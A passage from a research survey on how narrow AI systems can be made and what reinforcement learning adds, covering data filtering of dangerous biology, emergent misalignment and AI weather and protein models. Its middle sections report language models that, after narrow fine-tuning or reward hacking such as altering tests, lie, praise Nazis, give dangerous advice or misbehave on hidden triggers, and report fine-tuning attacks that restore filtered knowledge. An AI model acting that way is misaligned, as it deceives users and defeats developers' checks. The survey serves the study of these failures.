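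Yang's results also weaken the original case against reinforcement learning. Two models of 7 billion parameters showed no statistically supported loss on the same problems. Yang also re-examined nine publicly available trained models, including four that Yue and colleagues had relied on. Only one showed a statistically supported reversal, and that narrow result was no longer supported after correcting for the number of tests. Limits on answer length can distort these comparisons, because base models' answers often ramble. In one comparison, a limit of 8,000 tokens cut off 31 percent of the base model's answers but only 12 percent of the trained model's.

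The averages hide large differences between problems. On each of two AIME problems, the base model succeeded in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL training, it succeeded in 105 attempts on one problem and none on the other. Yang found that training helped with hard problems on average, and that the losses came from the 2 to 3 percent of problems on which the model had settled on a single wrong answer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise argues that such training helps when the model's most common answer is correct and can do harm when the correct answer is less common. A majority vote among chess players fails in the same way when most of them make the same blunder.

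*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that training enabled a model to solve some problems it had previously failed in all 256 attempts, although it could no longer solve some others. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains on both single and repeated attempts, but its method adds guidance from a teacher, so the model also gets new examples.

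Together, the experiments support a weaker version of Yue and colleagues' claim. Reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve, and it adds a few new ones near the edge of its ability. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls a similar view the current consensus. It also cites a proof that common reinforcement learning methods can't make progress on a problem that the base model never answers correctly.

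### From exam questions to long tasks

A program can check the answers to these mathematics problems, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied a task a little closer to ordinary work. They let a 7-billion-parameter model search a small set of documents up to five times before answering. For some questions, one search depended on the result of another. For example, the model had to find out who directed a film before it could look up the director's nationality.

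On 100 questions of this kind, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 81 at least once in 64 attempts. The untrained model solved 77, and one trained to imitate expert searches solved 73. Zhai and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had expanded what the agent could do. But the trained model gained only five questions that the untrained model had missed, and lost one that the untrained model had solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a result at least that favourable would happen about one time in nine. The advantage over imitation is more convincing, with nine questions gained and one lost. Even so, the researchers found that the training worked by favouring strategies the model already had, mainly strategies for using the information it found.

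Favouring strategies a model already has can amount to a new ability when a task has many steps. Suppose a task has 20 stages and a base model gets each one right half the time. It completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate at each stage to 90 percent, about one attempt in eight succeeds. The base model could already do every stage, but making a million attempts would be impractical, especially if each one spent money or sent messages to real people. Conditioning on such a rare success would also greatly weaken the guarantee against harm.

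Checking each stage separately would make sampling far more practical. If a program could recognize a correct stage, the base model would need about two draws per stage, or 40 in total. Programmers can often do something like this by running tests as they go. There is no reliable test for the middle stages of a business negotiation, and a failed offer changes what the other side will do next. The other side's choices also bring back the problem of luck, because a bold demand's past success may have depended on who received it.

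None of these experiments involved such conditions. The language models had at most 32 billion parameters, the searches used a fixed set of documents, and every new attempt started from the same position.

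## Experiments on whether narrow training produces a narrow system

If narrow systems are safer, developers need a way to make them. This is hard because the strongest AI system in almost any field is now general. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) point out in *On the creation of narrow AI* that the best models at mathematics and coding also contain knowledge of Roman history and home cooking.

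To build a specialized model, a developer can train a new model on a single field, or cut down a general model by deleting part of its network or leaving a subject out of its training data. The most common method is to fine-tune a general model on a narrow task. People call all of these models specialized, but they differ greatly in what they can do outside their field.

### A skill that needed broader practice

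Michaud and colleagues built a toy problem to test when training on one task alone fails. Each input is a string of four switch bits and 64 other bits. Each switch is assigned four of the other bits, and the network has to learn which ones. When one switch is on, the network must output whether the number of ones among its four bits is odd or even. When all four switches are on, it must do the same for the 16 bits assigned to them, taken together.

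The 16-bit task is very hard to learn directly, because a network that tracks 15 of the right bits and misses one does no better than chance. There are also far more combinations to search, about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, compared with about 635,000 ways to choose four. A network that has learned the four small tasks can solve the large one more easily by combining their answers, since the total is odd exactly when an odd number of the four groups are odd.

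The researchers trained 40 networks on equal amounts of all five tasks. Within two billion examples, 27 of the networks had learned the 16-bit task, typically in the first 200 million. The researchers trained another 40 networks on the 16-bit task alone, and none learned it within two billion examples.

The proposed explanation is that one layer of the network solves the small tasks and the next combines the answers. Networks with two hidden layers did learn the hard task faster and more often than networks with one hidden layer, of which 19 out of 40 succeeded. But the broader training also helped the networks with one hidden layer, so this can't be the whole explanation.

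Results like these might help explain why general models are so good at particular jobs. A model trained only on computer programs could struggle with a programming skill that depends on ordinary reading or arithmetic. But the extra tasks that helped in this experiment were components of the hard task. Nothing in the experiment suggests that a coding model needs to know about cooking, and a developer who knew the components of a skill could add only those. For most real skills, nobody has a list of the components, which is a good practical reason to train on everything.

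Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and don't know how often effects this strong occur in real work. They note that self-driving cars don't have to learn from a broad collection of text. AlphaFold 3 is another reason to doubt that every valuable skill needs general training.

### A video generator that solves mazes

A model trained for one purpose can also be broader than its developers intended. Veo 3, a Google DeepMind model from 2025, makes eight-second videos from a written prompt and a starting picture. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested it on 62 visual tasks, such as outlining objects, removing blur and showing how to roll a burrito. It had been trained for almost none of them. They tried each task 12 times and judged the videos themselves. They then measured seven tasks more carefully, bringing the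 total to 18,384 videos.

In one of the seven tasks, the model had to move a red circle through a maze to a green one without crossing a wall. Veo 3 solved 78 percent of the five-by-five mazes at least once in ten attempts, compared with 14 percent for Veo 2, which was released a few months earlier. In another task, the model had to pick out between one and nine animals and line them up. Veo 3 got the number right within ten attempts in up to 93 percent of cases, while Veo 2 did about as well as chance. Veo 3 scored 0.77 at tracing the edges in photographs, compared with 0.90 for the best specialized program. It lost some points for drawing edges that the human annotators had left out.

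It also had clear weaknesses. On visual analogies that involved rotating or reflecting a shape, it scored below the one-in-three rate expected from guessing. Rewording the prompt changed its success rate at completing symmetrical patterns by up to 64 percentage points. It failed to plan how to get a sofa through a small doorway. The best scores also overstate how useful the model is, because they allow ten attempts and a user would have to know which of the ten videos is right.

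The results are also harder to attribute to Veo alone because a language model rewrites each prompt before the video generator receives it. Wiedemer and colleagues think this language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. To check the other results, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, the starting pictures for the mazes, the symmetry puzzles and a robot navigation task. Gemini couldn't reliably solve them, so the video generator probably did much of the solving.

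Veo 3 is narrow only in its medium, because video from across the internet shows people, tools, animals, games and weather, and predicting what happens next requires some knowledge of all of them. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that narrow data produces broad abilities. It is good evidence that a model's output format is a poor guide to the range of its abilities.

The danger depends on what people connect to the model, as with a language model in a loop. Software might translate the frames into robot movements, though Wiedemer and colleagues didn't test this with real robots.

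### Deleting what a general model doesn't need

If a skill needs broad training, a developer could train a general model and then delete its other skills. This would be simple if each skill had its own neurons. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of their odd-or-even tasks, then tried to keep one family's hardest task and delete the other's. They removed the neurons that mattered least to the skill they wanted, then briefly retrained the network on that skill. Some of the unwanted skill could often still be recovered. The two skills were more entangled in some networks than in others, depending on the random numbers used to start training.

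They had more success when they first trained the network further on the wanted skill with an added penalty. The quantity to minimize was

prediction error + λ Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} θ_i²).

Here g stands for a neuron, the θ_i are the weights on its connections, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The square root keeps the pressure on a neuron's weights from fading as they shrink, so the weights of neurons that contribute nothing shrink almost to zero. Without it, many useless neurons would survive with small weights. After 10,000 training steps with this penalty, the researchers could delete more of the network and couldn't recover the unwanted skill at any level of deletion.

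They then compared three ways of making a small, specialized model: pruning (deleting parts of a large network and retraining what remains), distillation (here, training a small network to copy a large one's output probabilities), and training a small network from scratch. The target was 97 percent accuracy at recognizing handwritten even digits. The large network had 2,400 hidden neurons and scored 98.7 percent on all ten digits. Pruning reached the target with fewer examples than the other methods and could shrink the network to fewer than 25 hidden neurons, which the others couldn't do consistently.

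Pruning also worked best in a test with language models. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to specialize in Python code. For a given size and amount of Python text, the pruned model predicted the code better than models trained from scratch or distilled from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The comparison assumes that the general model already exists. The researchers call the result tentative, partly because they hadn't tuned the training settings for each size.

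Pruning looks less promising as a safety measure because, after enough retraining, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting those that mattered least for Python. In one case, by the time a model pruned by importance had returned to the original model's prediction error of about 1.3 nats, a randomly pruned one had reached 1.301. Llama's knowledge of Python doesn't seem to be stored separately from its other knowledge.

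The researchers also tested the pruned Llama models only on Python. These models were smaller and good at their task, but they might have kept a good deal of unrelated knowledge. The experiment therefore shows that pruning is an efficient way to specialize a model, but not that it makes the model narrow.

Whether pruning can do both may depend on how general models work. If their ability consists of many separate skills, Michaud and colleagues expect that developers could in principle transfer the ones they want. If it comes from a single method applied to everything, a narrow system as strong as a general one might be hard to build.

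### Leaving a subject out

Developers can also filter a dangerous subject out of the training data. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list. This removed 8.4 percent of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4 percent in the last phase. A less strict version sent flagged documents from the last phase to a second program and removed only those it classified as dangerous, which were 5 percent of all documents in that phase.

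Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge, where guessing should score 25. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the answers side by side. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version and somewhat above chance on multiple choice. They showed no clear loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

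Filtering showed its main advantage over other safeguards when the researchers tried to train the knowledge back in. Safeguards applied to a finished model usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning, up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the relevant science. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal response to harmful material.

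But 305 million tokens is less than 0.06 percent of the models' original training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that fine-tuning on this scale costs about $50, and treat that much fine-tuning as enough to reverse the filter's effect. Their estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model.

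An attacker may not need to retrain the model. When O'Brien and colleagues put a scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models could answer questions about it nearly as well as an unfiltered one. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract. The researchers also trained models on false biology, but this didn't clearly improve on filtering and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous material.

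More precise filters have since done better. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They hid individual medical words and phrases instead of discarding whole documents. At their largest model size, 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the computing to match the filtered model's medical performance. When they discarded whole documents, it needed about 1/30. The model trained with hidden words scored near chance on two medical exams, did slightly worse in biology and maintained its performance in other subjects.

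It was also easier to control. After further training to refuse medical questions, it refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model, but did not refuse ordinary requests noticeably more often. The model whose training data was filtered by removing whole documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained models to be bad at medicine. They filtered out medical documents and, every 50 training steps, adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of the removed text. The table shows how much medical text their largest models, with about a billion parameters, needed to catch up with an unfiltered model at predicting medical papers.

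| Method | Medical text needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Removing documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Removing documents, then suppressing medicine after training | 0.15 million |
| Hiding medical words | 0.23 million |
| Removing documents and suppressing medicine during training | 2.09 million |

The combined method made relearning 20 times slower than filtering alone, with little loss of general ability, and its advantage grew with model size. However, two million tokens is only about 0.01 percent of the text used to train the model. On medical exam questions, the combined method also no longer outperformed hiding words by the end of a longer attack.

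Michaud and colleagues' toy problem may explain why language models need so little further training to learn subjects that were filtered out of their training data. Their networks learned the 16-bit task quickly once they had learned its components. A filtered language model can already read, reason and follow a scientific argument, so it may need only the missing facts. By that logic, a model that had never learned to read would be much harder to turn into a biology expert, which is an argument for training narrow models from the start.

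Filtering is also difficult in subjects where helpful and harmful knowledge overlap. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of attacking and defending computers. It also lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that passed the filter.

### A dangerous subject inside a narrow field

Maiwald and colleagues tested data filtering on models that were already narrow. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, some with viral proteins in the training data and some without. The filtering was meant to keep the models useful for most of biology but poor at designing dangerous viruses.

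The filter became more effective as the models grew. One test compared a model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Between the smallest model and the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and by 0.071, about 36 percent as much, for the filtered models. On other proteins, the filtered models gained 99 percent as much as the unfiltered ones.

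The loss varied widely around this average, depending on the virus. The largest filtered model lost 0.34 on proteins from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but only 0.02 on those from influenza's family. Maiwald and colleagues could be confident of a loss on this test only for retroviruses. A safeguard that barely affects predictions about influenza would leave an important danger in place.

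Fine-tuning on the removed viral proteins restored the largest model's performance in 12 to 20 hours on one specialized chip, at a cost of $47 to $79. Afterwards the models were slightly worse at non-viral proteins, and they still couldn't hold a conversation or use a web browser. Their narrowness protects much better against loss of control than against misuse within biology.

### One bad habit that spreads

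Fine-tuning is the easiest way to specialize a model, but it leaves the rest of the model in place. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's general model GPT-4o on examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

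*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that misalignment didn't appear in control models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. Fine-tuning on insecure code therefore wasn't enough to cause it. The cause seemed to be training on examples in which the assistant gave people harmful code they hadn't asked for.

Other researchers have found the same effect in many models. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), training on insecure code made GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models less aligned. The training data doesn't have to be code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial and sports data. On 168 prompts outside those subjects, sampled eight times each, the models gave misaligned answers 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent of the time, respectively.

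These percentages are hard to compare between studies. Another language model usually grades the answers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the rate depends on the grader, the cutoff and the questions, which sometimes number fewer than ten. A model that has only become less capable can also look misaligned. Domingues and colleagues built a larger test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. For each fine-tuned model, they excluded questions on the subject it had been trained on.

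They applied the test to eight open models and 13 harmful datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models showed almost no misalignment. This is strong evidence that the harmful answers cause the misalignment, although they trained each model only once per dataset. They also found that models with the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. Earlier work they cite found that training on insecure code tended to make models seek control and violate privacy, while training on bad advice led them to recommend harmful things.

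Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules for one narrow task and found no strong case in which a model learned the task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. This suggests that the narrow habit is hard to teach without the broad one, though it doesn't rule out a method that would work.

Researchers disagree about why the behavior spreads. One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model already learned from its training text. A person who secretly gives customers unsafe code is probably dishonest in other ways, and a model that predicts people well would have learned this. This explanation would fit Tice and colleagues' finding that text about AI shapes how an assistant behaves. Other researchers attribute the spread to the training process.

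Reinforcement learning can produce a similar result without anyone writing bad examples. Developers reward a model for passing a test, and the model may engage in reward hacking, which means finding a way to pass without doing the work, such as altering the test. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied this in the kind of training Anthropic uses for its commercial models, and found that learning to reward-hack led to other kinds of misalignment. Their result is more worrying than the insecure-code experiment in one respect, because a developer could cause the problem by accident while trying to improve a model's programming.

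A model trained only on proteins couldn't fail like this. Bad training data would make its protein predictions worse, but it can't give distorted accounts of history or deceive users. GPT-4o had these abilities before anyone fine-tuned it, and a small amount of narrow training changed how it used them. A model cut down from a general one can still fail in whatever areas its developers left intact. A chatbot fine-tuned for one job also keeps abilities beyond that job, so its developer still has to test it as a general system.

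### Remedies that can hide the problem

Dubiński and colleagues tested three remedies for emergent misalignment. All three worked on the usual questions, but the models could still misbehave when a prompt resembled the bad training data.

The simplest remedy is to mix the bad examples with good ones. The researchers trained models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked them general questions with and without an instruction to write the answer inside Python code. The table gives the proportion of misaligned answers.

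| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Ordinary question | Answer written as code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who asked only ordinary questions would have thought these models were almost completely safe. Some misalignment remained even when insecure code made up 5 percent of the training data.

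Triggers unrelated to code can also work. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on recipes, and every fish recipe contained poison. When 20 percent of the recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but it gave them 8.7 percent of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. It answered general factual questions as accurately as before, so the training hadn't simply damaged it.

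Another remedy is to train the model on good examples afterwards. But models first trained on insecure code could still misbehave when the prompt contained code-related cues, even after training on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. MacDiarmid and colleagues had seen a similar pattern after they used human feedback to correct a model that had learned to reward-hack.

The remaining remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, for example by telling the model that it may reward-hack on coding tasks. The behaviour is then no longer evidence that the assistant is malicious. Anthropic has used this in training its models. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, it prevented misalignment on ordinary questions, but repeating the instruction later could bring the misalignment back,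 as could harmless instructions with similar wording and even some that meant the opposite.

The results also cast doubt on one of the original controls. Betley and colleagues had found no misalignment in models trained on insecure code for teaching. Dubiński and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the same training, and it misbehaved at a significant rate when they added a statement that the task was for educational purposes.

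Inoculation worked better when the training examples came from the model itself or included written reasoning. Both changes make the examples more like those in commercial reinforcement learning, but neither removed the problem entirely. Developers who rely on any of these remedies need to test the model on prompts that resemble the training data, and they can do that only if they know which of their examples were bad.

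## What narrow generative systems have delivered in use

Weather forecasters, protein designers and illustrators use conditional samples every day. Weather forecasting has the most informative record, because anyone can check a forecast within days and forecasting centres publish the errors in their forecasts.

| Field | Condition | Sample | Filter | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | The state of the atmosphere now and a few hours ago | One possible course of the next 15 days | Usually none | Forecasters, officials, farmers |
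| Protein design | The shape of a target molecule | A protein that might attach to it | A structure-predicting model, then a laboratory test | Scientists |
| Pictures and video | A caption, sometimes with a starting picture | A picture or clip | A person's eye | Designers and editors |

Weather forecasters keep every sample and count how many contain a storm, so they add no selection on top of the distribution the model learned. Protein designers may score thousands of designs and keep a few dozen. This is a form of best-of-n sampling, so the quality of the results depends heavily on how good the scorer is.

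### How a sampled forecast works

Conventional weather forecasts come from a supercomputer that takes an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and solves the physical equations for how air moves, warms and carries water. Small errors in the estimate grow quickly, so forecasting centres run the calculation dozens of times from slightly different starting points, producing a collection of possible futures called an ensemble. The usual standard of comparison is the ensemble from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

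At Google DeepMind, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, replaced the equations with a diffusion model trained on 40 years of past weather. It makes a forecast as follows:

1. Take the weather over the whole globe now and 12 hours ago. Each of these states has 84 quantities, such as temperature and wind at various heights, for about a million places.
2. Start with random noise, and have a neural network refine it repeatedly, given those two states, until it is a plausible 12-hour change in the weather.
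3. Add the change to the current state to get the next one.
4. Treat the new state as the current one and return to step 2. After 30 rounds, the forecast covers 15 days.
5. Start again with fresh noise to get a different future.

If a city has a gale on day six in 10 of 50 sampled futures, the forecast chance of a gale that day is 20 percent. A language model generates text in much the same way.

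Earlier AI forecasters had predicted something close to the average of the possible futures. If a storm might pass either north or south of a city, that average shows a weak storm spread across both paths, which is not realistic weather. GenCast's samples did not blur the possibilities together in this way. On weather from 2019, a year outside its training data, GenCast scored significantly better than ECMWF's ensemble on 97.4 percent of 1,320 combinations of weather variable, height and lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks). Each 15-day forecast took about eight minutes on one specialized chip.

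### The systems now in service

A diffusion model such as GenCast has to run its network many times for every step of the forecast. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor, FGN, that runs its network once per step. FGN draws 32 random numbers that alter the behaviour of the whole network, so each draw produces a different forecast that is still coherent across the globe. FGN is larger than GenCast and takes shorter, six-hour steps, but it produces a 15-day forecast eight times faster, in just under a minute.

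FGN learns by minimizing a standard score for ensembles:

average distance from the members to the outcome − half the average distance between members.

If three ensemble members predict 30, 33 and 36 degrees and the temperature reaches 36, they miss by 3 degrees on average and differ from one another by an average of 4. The score is the average miss minus half the average difference, or 3 − 2 = 1. Three members that all predicted 33 would score 3, which is worse. Over many forecasts, the score is lowest when the spread of the ensemble matches the real uncertainty. Training on this score is a kind of optimization, but it does not train the model to favor one sort of weather over another.

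ECMWF had already built a model around the same kind of score. Lang and Magnusson report in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that this model was more accurate than diffusion models and potentially needed much less computation to run. It went into service in July 2025 as AIFS ENS, alongside the physics-based ensemble. In ECMWF's annual review, *Forecast performance 2025*, Haiden and Chevallier report that errors in the centre's AI forecasts were typically 5 to 15 percent lower than in its physics-based ones. For rain, the gain was about 10 percent, equivalent to an extra half-day to a day of warning. The AI forecasts also placed tropical cyclones more accurately, but tended to make them too weak.

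Wind is a weak point for AI forecasts. In *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, Kocsis and Baran (2026) compared wind forecasts from ECMWF's AI and physics-based ensembles with measurements from 9,246 weather stations between July and November 2025. The physics-based ensemble was substantially better at every lead time, although statistical corrections removed much of the difference. ECMWF's advisory committee had said the AI forecasts were better for wind, especially over Europe and flat terrain, so which does better may depend on location.

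ECMWF says that its AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, is over ten times faster than its physics-based system and uses about a thousandth of the energy. NOAA (2025), the US weather forecasting agency, rated its AI ensemble comparable to its physics-based one while using about 9 percent of the computing. NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* now reports that the AI ensemble has an extra day of skill. In both NOAA accounts, combining the AI and physics-based ensembles gives the best forecasts.

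These figures leave out the energy used in training, as NOAA's Kleist pointed out, according to TechSpot. Training FGN's four networks, for example, took about 1,960 chip-days, enough to make 50 forecasts four times a day for nearly 40 years. If each forecast used a thousandth of the energy of a physics-based one, as at ECMWF, the training would have used about as much energy as running the physics-based ensemble for two weeks. This estimate is rough because it mixes figures from two different systems, but it suggests that training doesn't cancel the savings.

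The AI weather systems still depend on physics-based ones. ECMWF starts each AIFS ENS forecast from the physics-based system's estimate of the current weather. When it prepared a new version of that system in 2026, the existing AI model performed worse with the new starting data, so ECMWF had to upgrade both on the same day. The historical archive used for training also comes from combining observations with a physics-based model.

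### Weather beyond the record

Record-breaking weather is a practical test of how far a sampler can go beyond its data. Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the chess researchers, found that AI models underestimated how often records fell and by how much. But each model they tested gave a single forecast close to the average of the possible futures. If a forecaster correctly expects between 36 and 42 degrees, with an average of 39, a forecast of 39 will be 3 degrees too low on every day that reaches 42.

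Two later studies tested ensembles instead, using weather from 2022. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, counted a temperature as a record if it was higher than any from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and hour. Depending on lead time, 39 to 45 percent of the records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The share was only 11 to 21 percent for the operational version of GenCast and 9 to 17 percent for that of FGN.

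A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to between 9 and 16 percent, so part of the improvement was available without AI. But the corrected forecasts predicted too many records. On a score that also penalizes false alarms, the correction improved three-day forecasts of records by 14 percent, compared with 21 percent for GenCast and 24 percent for FGN.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles on cold and wind as well as heat. The ensembles were better for heat and cold at almost every lead time, even for records broken by a wide margin. As that margin grew, their advantage increased for heat but shrank for wind.

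The two studies disagree about what the physics-based ensemble gets wrong. Wessel and colleagues found that it predicted too few heat records, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted too many of the most extreme ones. The two studies' main results used different estimates of the actual weather. Van Velthoven and colleagues show that the choice of estimate alone can reverse a ranking of older models that give a single forecast. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that the choice of score can do the same.

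A local record also isn't necessarily outside the training distribution of a global weather model. London's heat in July 2022 was new to London, but the training data contained many days as hot in other places. The models were probably applying familiar patterns in an unfamiliar location. Doing so is valuable in a warming climate, but less demanding than predicting weather that has never happened anywhere.

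### Forecasts that people act on

The US National Hurricane Center first used AI models in its daily work in 2025. Its forecasters compare many models and issue one official forecast. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, found that Google DeepMind's ensemble slightly outperformed the official Atlantic track forecasts up to three days ahead. The official forecasts beat the other models and were better than any model at predicting when a storm would strengthen rapidly.

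DeepMind's lead has since grown. By early September 2026, the errors in its five-day storm track forecasts were as much as 30 percent lower than those in the official forecasts, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Its forecasts of storm strength were only about as accurate as the official ones, and a method that combines and corrects several models did better than either. Its forecasts also changed more from one update to the next. For Hurricane Lowell, which sideswiped Hawaii, it had the lowest average track error, but the official forecast shifted east more steadily. An official deciding whether to evacuate an island may reasonably prefer a slightly less accurate forecast that doesn't swing back and forth every six hours.

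Google DeepMind's own claims are stronger. Its *WeatherNext* (2026) says the model's three-day cyclone forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones, based on storms from 2023 and 2024. The claim accompanies a paper in *Nature* whose co-authors include hurricane centre staff, so it has had more outside scrutiny than a typical product announcement. The company also credits the model with helping forecasters predict that Hurricane Melissa would intensify rapidly before it struck Jamaica in 2025. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett agrees that AI guidance was very valuable for Melissa, but he warns against judging a tool by one storm. Asked whether AI will replace human forecasters, he answers with a "resounding 'no'".

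Better forecasts are valuable only if they change what people do. Price and colleagues estimated this value by assuming that people prepare whenever the expected savings exceed the cost. If preparing for a heatwave costs a twentieth of the damage it would prevent, they prepare whenever the chance of a heatwave is above 5 percent. For extreme heat, the calculated benefit of following GenCast under this rule was 1.9 times that of following ECMWF's ensemble, with each measured against relying on historical averages. The calculation assumes an ideal decision-maker, and nobody observed the savings.

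In 2025 a government-led programme in India sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to 38 million farmers, who may lose their seed if they plant too early. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, report that the forecasts captured an unusual pause of several weeks in the monsoon's progress. The University of Chicago, which led the evaluation of the models, says the final forecast blended ECMWF's AI system, a Google model and historical rainfall records.

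In an earlier experiment in the state of Telangana, farmers who received a monsoon forecast a month ahead changed what they planted and avoided substantial losses, according to the University of Chicago. Together, these results make it likely that the 2025 forecasts were worth money to farmers. They don't show how much of that value came from AI, since an older forecasting method might have provided some of it.

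### Proteins that attach to a target

Many drugs work by attaching to a particular protein in the body. In 2023 Joseph Watson and colleagues published RFdiffusion, a diffusion model that designs new proteins to do this, in *Nature*. Designers condition the model on the target's shape and, optionally, the spot where the new protein should attach. The model starts with a random arrangement of protein building blocks and refines it into a backbone. A second network proposes an amino-acid sequence that should fold into that backbone. AlphaFold 2 then predicts the sequence's structure, and the designers discard any protein whose predicted structure doesn't match the intended one. A laboratory makes and tests the rest.

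Watson and colleagues tested fewer than 100 designs for each of five targets, and 19 percent attached to their target. Their group's earlier physics-based method had succeeded roughly a hundredth as often on the same targets, so the group had needed to test thousands of designs. The generator accounts for only part of this improvement. Nathaniel Bennett and colleagues, from the same group, reported in 2023 that filtering alone, using structure-predicting networks, raised success rates nearly tenfold.

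Optimization is a strong alternative to sampling in protein design. BindCraft, which Martin Pacesa and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, repeatedly adjusts a design to improve AlphaFold 2's assessment of it. Its success rates ranged from 10 to 100 percent depending on the target. Different targets and definitions of success make a direct comparison with RFdiffusion unreliable. Still, a narrow optimizer can clearly design proteins at least reasonably well, and it outputs only proteins. The safety of a protein design system therefore depends more on its narrowness than on its use of sampling, though either method can be misused.

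Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that 9 to 88 percent of its AlphaProteo system's designs succeeded for seven targets, depending on the target, and that the system failed on an eighth. In 2025 the start-up Chai Discovery claimed a 16 percent success rate for antibodies, which are harder to design, with at most 20 attempts per target. Both companies first published these results in their own technical reports, without peer review.

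To become a drug, a protein that attaches to its target must also be safe, survive in the body, reach the right tissue and help patients. If developing a drug takes 12 years and finding the molecule takes two, finding it instantly would shorten the process by only 17 percent. Design tools would be worth much more if they also made candidates less likely to fail in trials, but only trials can show whether they do.

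Rentosertib, a small molecule that Insilico Medicine designed with generative chemistry software, has produced encouraging results in patients with a disease that scars the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 less. The trial mainly tested safety, and each group had fewer than 20 people, so the difference could easily shrink in a larger trial. The result is good evidence that a generative system can contribute to a plausible drug, but it does not yet show that the drug is effective.

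### Pictures people pay for

There is little evidence so far of narrow generative models being used in materials science. MatterGen, a Microsoft diffusion model that Claudio Zeni and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, generates crystals with requested properties. The team made one in a laboratory and measured a stiffness of 169 gigapascals, against the 200 they had requested. That is impressive for a new material, but it is still a long way from a product.

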